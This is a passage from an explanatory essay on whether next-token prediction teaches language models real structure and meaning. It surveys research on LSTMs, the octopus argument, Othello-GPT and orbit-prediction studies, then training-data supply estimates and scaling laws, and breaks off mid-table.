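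However, the network could close brackets and quotation marks that it had opened some 30 characters before, which neither the memoizer nor PAQ could do. In one test, researchers gave a network trained on machine-learning papers the characters "(ABC et al", which appeared nowhere in its training text. It continued with a year and a closing bracket, as in "(ABC et al., 2003)". Without the opening bracket, it put the brackets around the year instead, as in "ABC et al. (2003b)". Removing the bracket made no difference to the memoizer or PAQ, because both depend on exact matches with earlier text. Yet PAQ had the lowest loss of the three, so at this level a better score did not mean that a model had learned more of the text's structure.

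Other tests of the same network gave weaker results. The researchers shuffled seven consecutive words from *Anna Karenina*, left two words in place on either side, and had the models score all 5,040 possible orders. The network ranked the original order highest 34% of the time and the memoizer 27%. Both are far above chance, so the memoizer's method was enough for most of this ability. When the network continued the list "England, Spain, France, Germany," one attempt ended with "and Massachusetts" and another with "cars, and direct schools".

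Karpathy's (2015) blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, published with free code, brought such experiments to a wide audience. Karpathy trained LSTMs on Shakespeare, Wikipedia, a geometry textbook and 474 megabytes of C code from the Linux project. At a glance, the output resembled the training text. The Shakespeare had named speakers and lines of verse, and the code had comments, indentation and matching brackets. On a close reading, though, the output was incoherent. The code used variables it had never declared, and the mathematics opened a proof but closed it as a lemma.

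Karpathy also printed samples from different stages of training on *War and Peace*. Spaces between words appeared first, then quotation marks and full stops, then short common words, then longer ones. Topics that ran over several words came much later. Branwen's table has the same order. One cell in a trained network switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them, although nobody had programmed it to. Still, Karpathy warned that recurrent networks memorise sequences extremely well but don't always generalise in the right way.

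Goldberg replied in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* that readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. He wrote a short program that counts which character follows each run of n characters in Shakespeare and then generates text by sampling from those counts. With n = 4 the output read like English, and with n = 7 or 10 he judged it about as good as Karpathy's. On source code, however, the program could not keep brackets and indentation in order even with n = 20, because it had no memory of which brackets and blocks it had opened. Goldberg was impressed that the LSTM had learned this memory from the text, though a programmer could add it to the counting program by hand.

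Karpathy and colleagues then compared LSTMs with models that counted sequences of up to about 20 characters. On *War and Peace*, their best LSTM had a loss of 1.56 bits per character, against 1.72 for the counting model. The LSTM took up at most 11 megabytes, and the counts took up 3 gigabytes. On Linux code, the LSTM's advantage in predicting a closing brace grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back, then stayed level. An LSTM also gave a small example of a network applying a pattern beyond the range in which it learned it. One of its cells kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could pass corrections back over only 100.

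The same study also contains the best early evidence that training might not go beyond surface patterns. The researchers counted an error whenever a model gave the correct character a probability below 1/2. A network with 26 times as many weights as a small one made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but 81% of that improvement came from errors that a table of counts over at most nine characters could have fixed. The other kinds of error hardly changed, including errors on repeated names. If an LSTM failed to predict "Mary" the first time the name came up in a sentence, it nearly always failed in the same way the second time. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that progress might need new designs and not just larger networks. Their evidence supported this, but the training text was most of a single novel, with fewer than 3 million characters, and the small network had only 50,000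 weights.

### Grammar, sentiment and the last word of a passage

English grammar is a harder test than brackets, because a verb agrees with its subject, which may not be the nearest noun. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that relies on nearby words will predict "is". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested this on sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM trained specifically to choose between singular and plural verbs was wrong less than 1% of the time. One trained only to predict the next word was wrong nearly 7% of the time, and it did worse than chance when a noun like "cabinet" came between the subject and the verb. The paper concluded that next-word prediction does not provide enough signal for learning this kind of grammar.

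Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned this conclusion about two years later in *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically*. They trained larger and better-tuned LSTMs on next-word prediction alone, in four languages, and tested them on grammatical but meaningless sentences, so that the models couldn't get the verb right by knowing which words usually go together. The networks chose the right form well above chance, and in Italian they were not far behind people. The text had contained enough information to learn agreement, but the 2016 network had not made use of it. Today's large models rarely get agreement wrong in English.

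In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, a property less tied to grammar. That unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 92% accuracy, close to what Dai and Le had achieved by training on labelled examples. The network wrote praise when the researchers fixed the unit at a high value and complaints when they fixed it at a low one.

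This "sentiment neuron" showed that a model trained to predict text could learn a concept nobody had labelled. But sentiment is a favourable case, because a reviewer's opinion affects the choice of words throughout the review. Knowing that opinion improves many predictions, whereas knowing about the lost bag of keys improves only one.

*The LAMBADA Dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test closer to the lost bag example. It used passages from novels whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage but not after reading only the last sentence. None of the language models tested got more than 1% right. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage got about 7% right, because the answer was often the name of a character mentioned earlier. Karpathy's LSTMs had failed in much the same way with "Mary".

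LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that the nearby words aren't enough to predict it. GPT-2 reached 53% in 2019, or 63% with a filter that removed words unlikely to end a sentence. GPT-3 reached 76% in 2020, and 86% when its input included a few solved examples. Some of this improvement has little to do with understanding stories. Many of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable next words that couldn't be the last word of a sentence, and both the filter and the examples corrected for that. Transformers are also good at copying a name from earlier in a text. But a model still has to determine which name to copy, and the rise from 1% to 76% is hard to explain if models learn only surface patterns. LAMBADA has long been too easy to separate the leading models.

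### The octopus and the bear

In 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that better scores of this kind were irrelevant. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, defines the meaning of an expression as its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A language model is trained only on the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form. They argued that it cannot learn the relation because its training data doesn't include what speakers intend to communicate.

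They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly with the sort of praise B used to give. Then an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

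The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about what counts as meaning. It predicts that a system trained on form will fail when a situation is new and the answer depends on how things work. This has not held up for language models, since any current chatbot can give sensible advice about sticks and bears. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas the models have read many descriptions of bears, sticks and fights. Bender and Koller could reply that the models have simply met more of the questions before, but that explanation becomes weaker as models answer more kinds of new question.

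If meaning is by definition a relation to things outside language, then even perfect answers would not show that a model with no contact with such things has grasped any meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected this definition in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. People understand many words for things that they have never encountered or that don't exist. Mahoney's example of the blind person who knows the colour of the sky is similar.

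Whether form carries information about the world is a separate question that researchers can test. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described small grid worlds to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of what a word such as "left" referred to. The largest model could then often apply related words, such as "right", correctly. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

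Bender and Koller had also argued that a system trained on Java code alone, without inputs and outputs, could not learn what the programs do. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues examined this mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Programs often contain assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value. They proved that a learner who can check assertions can work out which expressions are equivalent, provided that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. When values depend on context, as they do with variables, the task can become impossible for any computer. This supports Bender and Koller in the worst case, but it doesn't establish that ordinary code or English is such a case, and neither was designed to be uninformative.

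### Othello boards

Board games allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows what the symbols refer to. In Othello, each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. A move is legal only if it flips something, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which keep changing. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model reliably produced legal moves, including in games that were not in its training data. It might have done this by keeping track of the board or by using statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

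To find out, the researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it succeeded. They then altered that activity to correspond to a different board, for instance with one disc flipped, and Othello-GPT switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe was a fairly capable network and might itself have worked out the board from the moves, which weakens the first result.

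Neel Nanda and colleagues removed that doubt in 2023. Li's team had looked for black and white discs, but Nanda's team looked for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and discs belonging to the opponent. With this change, a probe that only takes weighted sums was enough to identify them, and such a probe is too simple to play through a game. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives its accuracy as over 99%. It also cites similar findings about ordinary text: the language model Llama-2 represents the locations of places and the dates of events in a form that a weighted sum can read out.

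This is good evidence against the view that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired and uses a representation of the board, and that someone may call this understanding within the game. It objects to the inference that a system with a model of one world can make a model of another. A traveller can use a map well without being able to draw one of unfamiliar country.

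### Planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sequence model would apply what it had learned to a new task. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is an exact match).

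The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depends on one mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time.

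The same team returned to Othello with a different test. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled openings, and looked at its predictions for other openings. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that works from the board should treat two orders of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and should treat different positions differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because such positions are interchangeable for predicting the next move.

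Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model relied on shortcuts that fit the training task. But when they fine-tuned models to report which colour had more discs, the transformer with Othello training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without it. Othello training had evidently taught the model a good deal about the board, but this knowledge helped with some questions more than others and was not a complete representation of the board that the model could apply to any new task.

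They also ran a small test on three leading reasoning models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the correct force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out as well as calculate them. Newer models have since replaced all three.

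In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Nothing in this scheme indicates that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that it did so only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the true positions and those they could read from its tokens. Because the network couldn't measure distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

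They then trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise to make the models more stable. A transformer that could see the last 100 positions learned Kepler's description. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When a transformer could see only the last two positions, probes read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Such probes show that the information is present, but they don't show that the network has a law it could apply elsewhere. Still, some transformers can clearly learn forces.

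The transformer with the longer context predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. So in this experiment, the model that followed Kepler's description had a lower error than the one that followed Newton's. The simulated planets in both studies did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a model could predict it perfectly without any notion of force. Training on prediction favours a deeper law over a shortcut only where the law predicts better. Human writing has many more such cases than a list of orbits, including physics problems, tide tables and accounts of spacecraft that fire their engines. A model that can only fit ellipses will get those wrong.

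## Whether there would be enough text

A model can learn to make a rare inference only if its training text contains enough examples. An inference that comes up once in a million characters appears about 100 times in 100 megabytes of text and 100 million times in 100 terabytes. Before 2020 nobody knew which amount was closer to what a network would need, and guesses differed by a factor of at least 100,000.

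### Early estimates

*The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney's outline of his doctoral research from around 2000, gave one of the lowest estimates of the text needed. Mahoney plotted how well each of more than 30 published language models predicted English against its size, then extended the trend to the range Shannon had estimated for human readers. He concluded that a solution to the "AI problem" would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text, or 100 megabytes to 10 gigabytes. A model that retains all its training text needs at least as much memory as the compressed text, or 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bits at about 1 bit per character. Turing had guessed 10⁹ bits in 1950, without explaining why.

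Two estimates about people supported the same conclusion. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from rates of learning and forgetting, that human long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits. Mahoney estimated that someone who spends several hours a day talking, listening, reading or writing gets through about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. He even thought that a much larger training set would do harm, because a program could then judge a sentence by how often it had occurred and would have less need to learn grammar and meaning.

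The weak point was the choice of Shannon's range as the target. Even a perfect extrapolation to it would have given only the amount of text needed to match people's average loss, and GPT-2 later matched that loss without being generally intelligent.

The pessimists had no comparable estimate, but they expected the number to be very large because logic and common sense rarely affect the next word. Branwen's list of possible failures mentions petabytes of text. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, so that is at least 100,000 times Mahoney's upper figure.

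### Early experiments with more text

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) complained that researchers still compared methods on a million words or fewer when hundreds of billions were available online. They chose the task of deciding which of two easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a gap. Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers without anyone labelling examples by hand.

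A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows that small experiments could be misleading about whether more text would help and which method would work best. When they trained one method on growing portions of a million-word collection, its accuracy seemed to level off. They then gave five methods up to a billion words, though one could not handle more than 100 million, and accuracy kept rising by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on 1 million. A simple method that only counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

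Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the context contained a helpful word that had not appeared in its training text, which more text could fix. In another 42%, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", the features available to the method were not enough to determine the answer however much text it was trained on, so these errors needed a better learner. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, added that even the frequencies of some words had not stabilized after a billion words.

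By 2009, Google engineers had much more experience with large collections of text. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) drew on speech recognition and machine translation, where simple models with a lot of data had consistently beaten elaborate models with less. The simple models were mostly n-gram models, and the article called memorisation "a good policy" for anyone with enough text. In 2006, Google had published counts from a trillion words of English web pages. Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* described this text as containing all the banality of the web along with the collected works of Twain and Dickens. In 2007, according to KubeDojo's *The Accidental Corpus*, Google researchers described n-gram models built on 2 trillion tokens.

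"Large Language Models in Machine Translation" (2007) described a model trained on up to two trillion tokens. That is more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3 thirteen years later, yet no one considered the model generally intelligent. "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) argued that simple models with a lot of data outperform more elaborate models with less. This was correct for translation, but it concerned models that store what they have seen. Whether more text would also produce reasoning depended on having a network that could use it.

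The recurrent network of 2011 gave the doubters some evidence that adding text alone would not improve a model much. When Sutskever and colleagues moved from about 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text to a collection of over a gigabyte, the loss on new text fell only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character. On *New York Times* articles, it fell from 1.48 to 1.47.

The losses on the training text suggest another explanation, that the network was too small to benefit from more text. With the smaller Wikipedia set, it scored 1.53 on text it had trained on and 1.60 on new text, a gap that more data can help to close. With the larger set, the losses were 1.54 and 1.55, so even a hundred gigabytes would have gained almost nothing more, because the network could not fit its own training text any better. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that a network of this size was already fairly well trained on 100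 megabytes, and speculated that networks with billions of connections might do much better through brute force.

### How much text the models used

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Among recent models whose developers publish a figure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, is one of the largest. DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" tokens, and The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the Pro version at 33 trillion. For people, the blog Educating Silicon estimates 30 million words by the age of 5 and 150 million by the age of 20. At about four characters per token, which is a fair average for English, the figures compare as follows:

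| Training text or experience | Characters |
|---|---|
| Mahoney's estimate of what AI would need | 100 million to 10 billion |
| A person's language by age 5 | 160 million |
| A person's language by age 20 | 800 million |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.2 trillion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 60 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 130 trillion |

GPT-2 was trained on 4 times Mahoney's upper figure, GPT-3 on 120 times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 13,000 times. His estimate was far too low for the methods people used. But the fear of 2020 was also wrong, since GPT-3 could learn new tasks from examples after training on roughly a thousandth of a petabyte.

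DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 165,000 times as much language as a 20-year-old has encountered, so a person learns far more from each word. This gap doesn't show that text lacks the information a learner needs, because an inefficient way of extracting that information could also produce it. The comparison also somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn from language. A child hears words while looking at the things they refer to, can ask questions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The model also learns a wider range of things than any 20-year-old knows, including dozens of languages, several legal systems and a good deal of organic chemistry.

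The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting entrants to 10 million or 100 million words, about as much as a child hears. According to its organisers, the best entries in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly covered grammar and, after fine-tuning, language understanding, so a child's quantity of text seems to be enough to learn much of a language's structure. It has not been enough for the broad knowledge and problem-solving of large models, which the competition hardly tests. The 2024 winner combined next-token prediction with filling in hidden words, and entries that used more compute tended to score higher. The 2025 round added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher's feedback, as children do.

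### What a child sees

Yann LeCun thinks that a count of the words a child hears leaves out most of what the child learns from. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a company that builds models of the physical world. He has repeated the same calculation for years, most recently in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100 and describes as nearly all the text publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina,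 2026) reports the same argument from a conference in Paris that July.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that a byte from the eye is worth about as much as a byte of text. This is doubtful, because one view of a room is nearly the same as the view a tenth of a second earlier, whereas people write mostly to tell someone something new. In Mahoney's figures for sound, speech of reasonable quality takes about 8,000 bits per second after compression, but a transcript of the same words takes only about 20. The transcript leaves out information such as tone and the speaker's identity, which is worth something, but hardly 400 times as much as the words.

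Sight can be converted in a similar way. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, counts a second of video as about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, the child's four years of seeing come to 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the model's training text. The study used the rate to compare stocks of data and didn't measure how much anyone learns from video, so the true number could be very different. The calculation mostly shows that LeCun's comparison depends on the conversion rate.

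What blind people can learn is a stronger objection to the calculation. A child who is blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes and can still become a lawyer or a mathematician, so human-level intelligence can't require that much visual data. Blind children do, however, learn about space and objects by touch and hearing, which a text model also lacks. LeCun has a stronger case about physical skills, which Mahoney's argument didn't cover. A model that can hold a typed conversation might still be unable to control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

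LeCun's recent research suggests that text contains more about the visible world than his slogan implies. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) measured how closely the internal representations of text models match those of models trained on images. The paper's preferred method trains a model to give matching representations to two descriptions of the same scene. It needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to match the image models equally well. A text model trained this way, with 109 million weights, matched image models better than every language model tested, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what things look like. But the small model also learned from text, so the text contained that information.

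### The stock of human text

Even a method that wastes text works if there is enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that makes around 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for growth and for the uncertainty in each number, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, or about 2 petabytes, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. If models had needed several petabytes of good text, the pessimists would have been right that there was too little.

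Much of the web is repetitive or worthless for training, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can train on the same text more than once. A fifth of the web's 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, which is their central estimate of the effective stock, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

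The largest training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and contained around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If that trend continued, with some allowance for limits on computing power, developers would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use it up sooner.

An earlier version of the study, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only books, papers and a limited amount of web material as high-quality. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked collections, and that repeating text did little harm, so the estimate of the stock grew severalfold. The forecast deserves some caution because the predicted date moved by four years in the two years between versions.

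The published figures for 2026 suggest that training sets have grown more slowly than the trend. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would have turned 10 trillion tokens into 58 trillion in two years, or Llama 3's 15 trillion into 86 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, about a ninth of the effective stock. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their training sets, which may well be larger.

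### Making the text go further

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023, and Villalobos and colleagues report that repetition could make up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. That means four passes over one page help nearly as much as one pass over four different pages. Further passes help less. The fitted formula implies that repetition can multiply the effective size of a training set by a factor of 3 to 15 at most, and reaching the upper end would take so many passes that Villalobos and colleagues assumed a factor of no more than 5.

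Filtering can improve a model even though it leaves less text to train on. In one experiment, the best results came from discarding half of a set of web pages that had already passed through ordinary filters and had duplicates removed. Now that models write part of the web, filtering is also used to remove machine-generated text. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" from its web data and added more languages, scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek also pays to license some of its data.

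Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the training data could compensate for losing up to 75% of the ordinary text. Developers have since relied heavily on code and mathematics. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Alibaba concentrated on general knowledge, coding and mathematics when it expanded the training set of its Qwen models from 7 to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. The supply is limited, though. By Educating Silicon's estimates, there are 0.78 trillion tokens of public code and about 1 trillion of academic articles, and private code may amount to 20 trillion.

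Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, has no such limit, but a model can pass on its own mistakes and blind spots through it. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Their experiment shows the danger of replacing human text, not of adding to it. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) raises two milder problems: nobody can verify the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and its language is less varied than people's.

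The first of these problems goes away where a program can check the answer. A developer can have a model write a thousand solutions to a programming exercise, then run them and keep those that pass. This probably explains why, according to Villalobos and colleagues in 2024, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

Since then, developers have also found synthetic text useful for teaching models plain facts. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training ten times on the same source text with training once on each of ten rewordings of it by a language model. The model answered about 24% of questions correctly on a factual test after repetition and 29% after rewording. The rewordings contained no new information about the world, but they evidently helped the model learn what was already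 in the text.

A small model can also be trained to match a larger model's probabilities for the next word, instead of just the word that came next. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* gives the example of the Ministral 3 models, whose developers repeatedly cut down a model with 24 billion weights and retrained what was left to match the original. This is an efficient way to make small models, but someone has to train the large one first.

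Images and video would add a lot of material. Villalobos and colleagues estimated, using the same rough conversion as before, that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Current leading models take in pictures and sound, and need them for tasks that involve seeing and hearing. The evidence that pictures and sound improve a model's use of language is weaker. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' own baseline models, though the models were tiny by commercial standards.

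Developers can also train larger models on the same amount of text. In a simple calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that doing so could improve models as much as 100 times more compute with enough text to match, before the gains levelled off.

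## Whether models could be made large enough

Researchers were using computing power to forecast machine intelligence before any language model was worth enlarging. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose job engineers understood fairly well. A program needed about a billion instructions per second to do that job, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Around 2009 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also used the growth of computing power to forecast human-level AI in about 2028. Branwen judged in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that such forecasts were holding up.

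These forecasts covered when the hardware would be available, but not which program would run on it. In 2011, Sutskever and colleagues came closer to a claim about sequence models when they speculated that "brute force alone" might make much larger networks better, but they didn't estimate how much better.

The opposing fear was that models would need to be impossibly large. Branwen's figure of a hundred orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at about 10⁸⁰. The figure was an illustration, not an estimate, but in 2011 nobody had measurements that could rule it out.

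### How loss falls with size, text and compute

The measurements came from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The usual form is

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, though model size or the amount of text can take its place. L∞ is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks as C grows. On a graph where each step along either axis is a multiplication by ten, the part of the loss above L∞ falls along a straight line. A researcher can train a few small models, draw the line through their results and extend it to estimate the loss a larger model should reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ from one range to another, so a scaling law describes a particular range and may not hold outside it.

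Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found such lines in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They noted that no theory yet explained the slopes.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the most influential measurements for text. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted one formula for each thing that could hold a model back:

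L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The loss is in nats per token. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are plentiful. None includes a minimum loss, because the runs were too far from that minimum to reveal it. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. At a fixed number of weights, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

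Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections to the weights takes another four operations per weight.

The small exponents are the important part. OpenAI's later runs for GPT-3 gave a loss proportional to C^(−0.048), which works out as follows:

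| Increase in compute | Loss as a share of the original | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.895 | 10% |
| 100 times | 0.802 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 0.718 | 28% |
| 1 million times | 0.515 | 48% |

Halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute. That is a huge increase for the improvement by most standards, but it is far less than a hundred orders of magnitude, and the loss showed no sign of levelling off within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

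Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not keep falling indefinitely, because the entropy of text sets a floor. Their formulas also contradicted each other at large enough scale. The formulas implied that the best use of extra compute was to enlarge the model and add very little text, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of text. The two predictions met at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion weights, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, though the first three figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the formulas to fail at or before that point, and conjectured that a model that reached it would have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats per token would be roughly the entropy of language.

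### The correction of 2022

The contradiction depended on increasing the training text much more slowly than the compute. The recommendation for ten times the compute was a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Accordingly, most large models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and used three methods to find the best division of compute between model size and text. In one method, they fixed the compute at each of nine levels, tried a range of model sizes and trained each model on as many tokens as the compute allowed. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between.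 All three methods gave nearly the same rule, that size and text should increase in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times as many weights and be trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per weight.

The earlier error arose because Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length and read off losses along the way. Developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as a run nears its planned end, and these last adjustments lower the loss noticeably. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. This made short training look less effective than it is and distorted their estimate of the best balance between model size and training data. Many of their models also had fewer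 than 100 million weights, and the best balance shifts somewhat with scale.

The third method gave a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number estimates the entropy of the text in nats per token. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third is the penalty for limited text. Putting in the published sizes of three models shows what had gone wrong:

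| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
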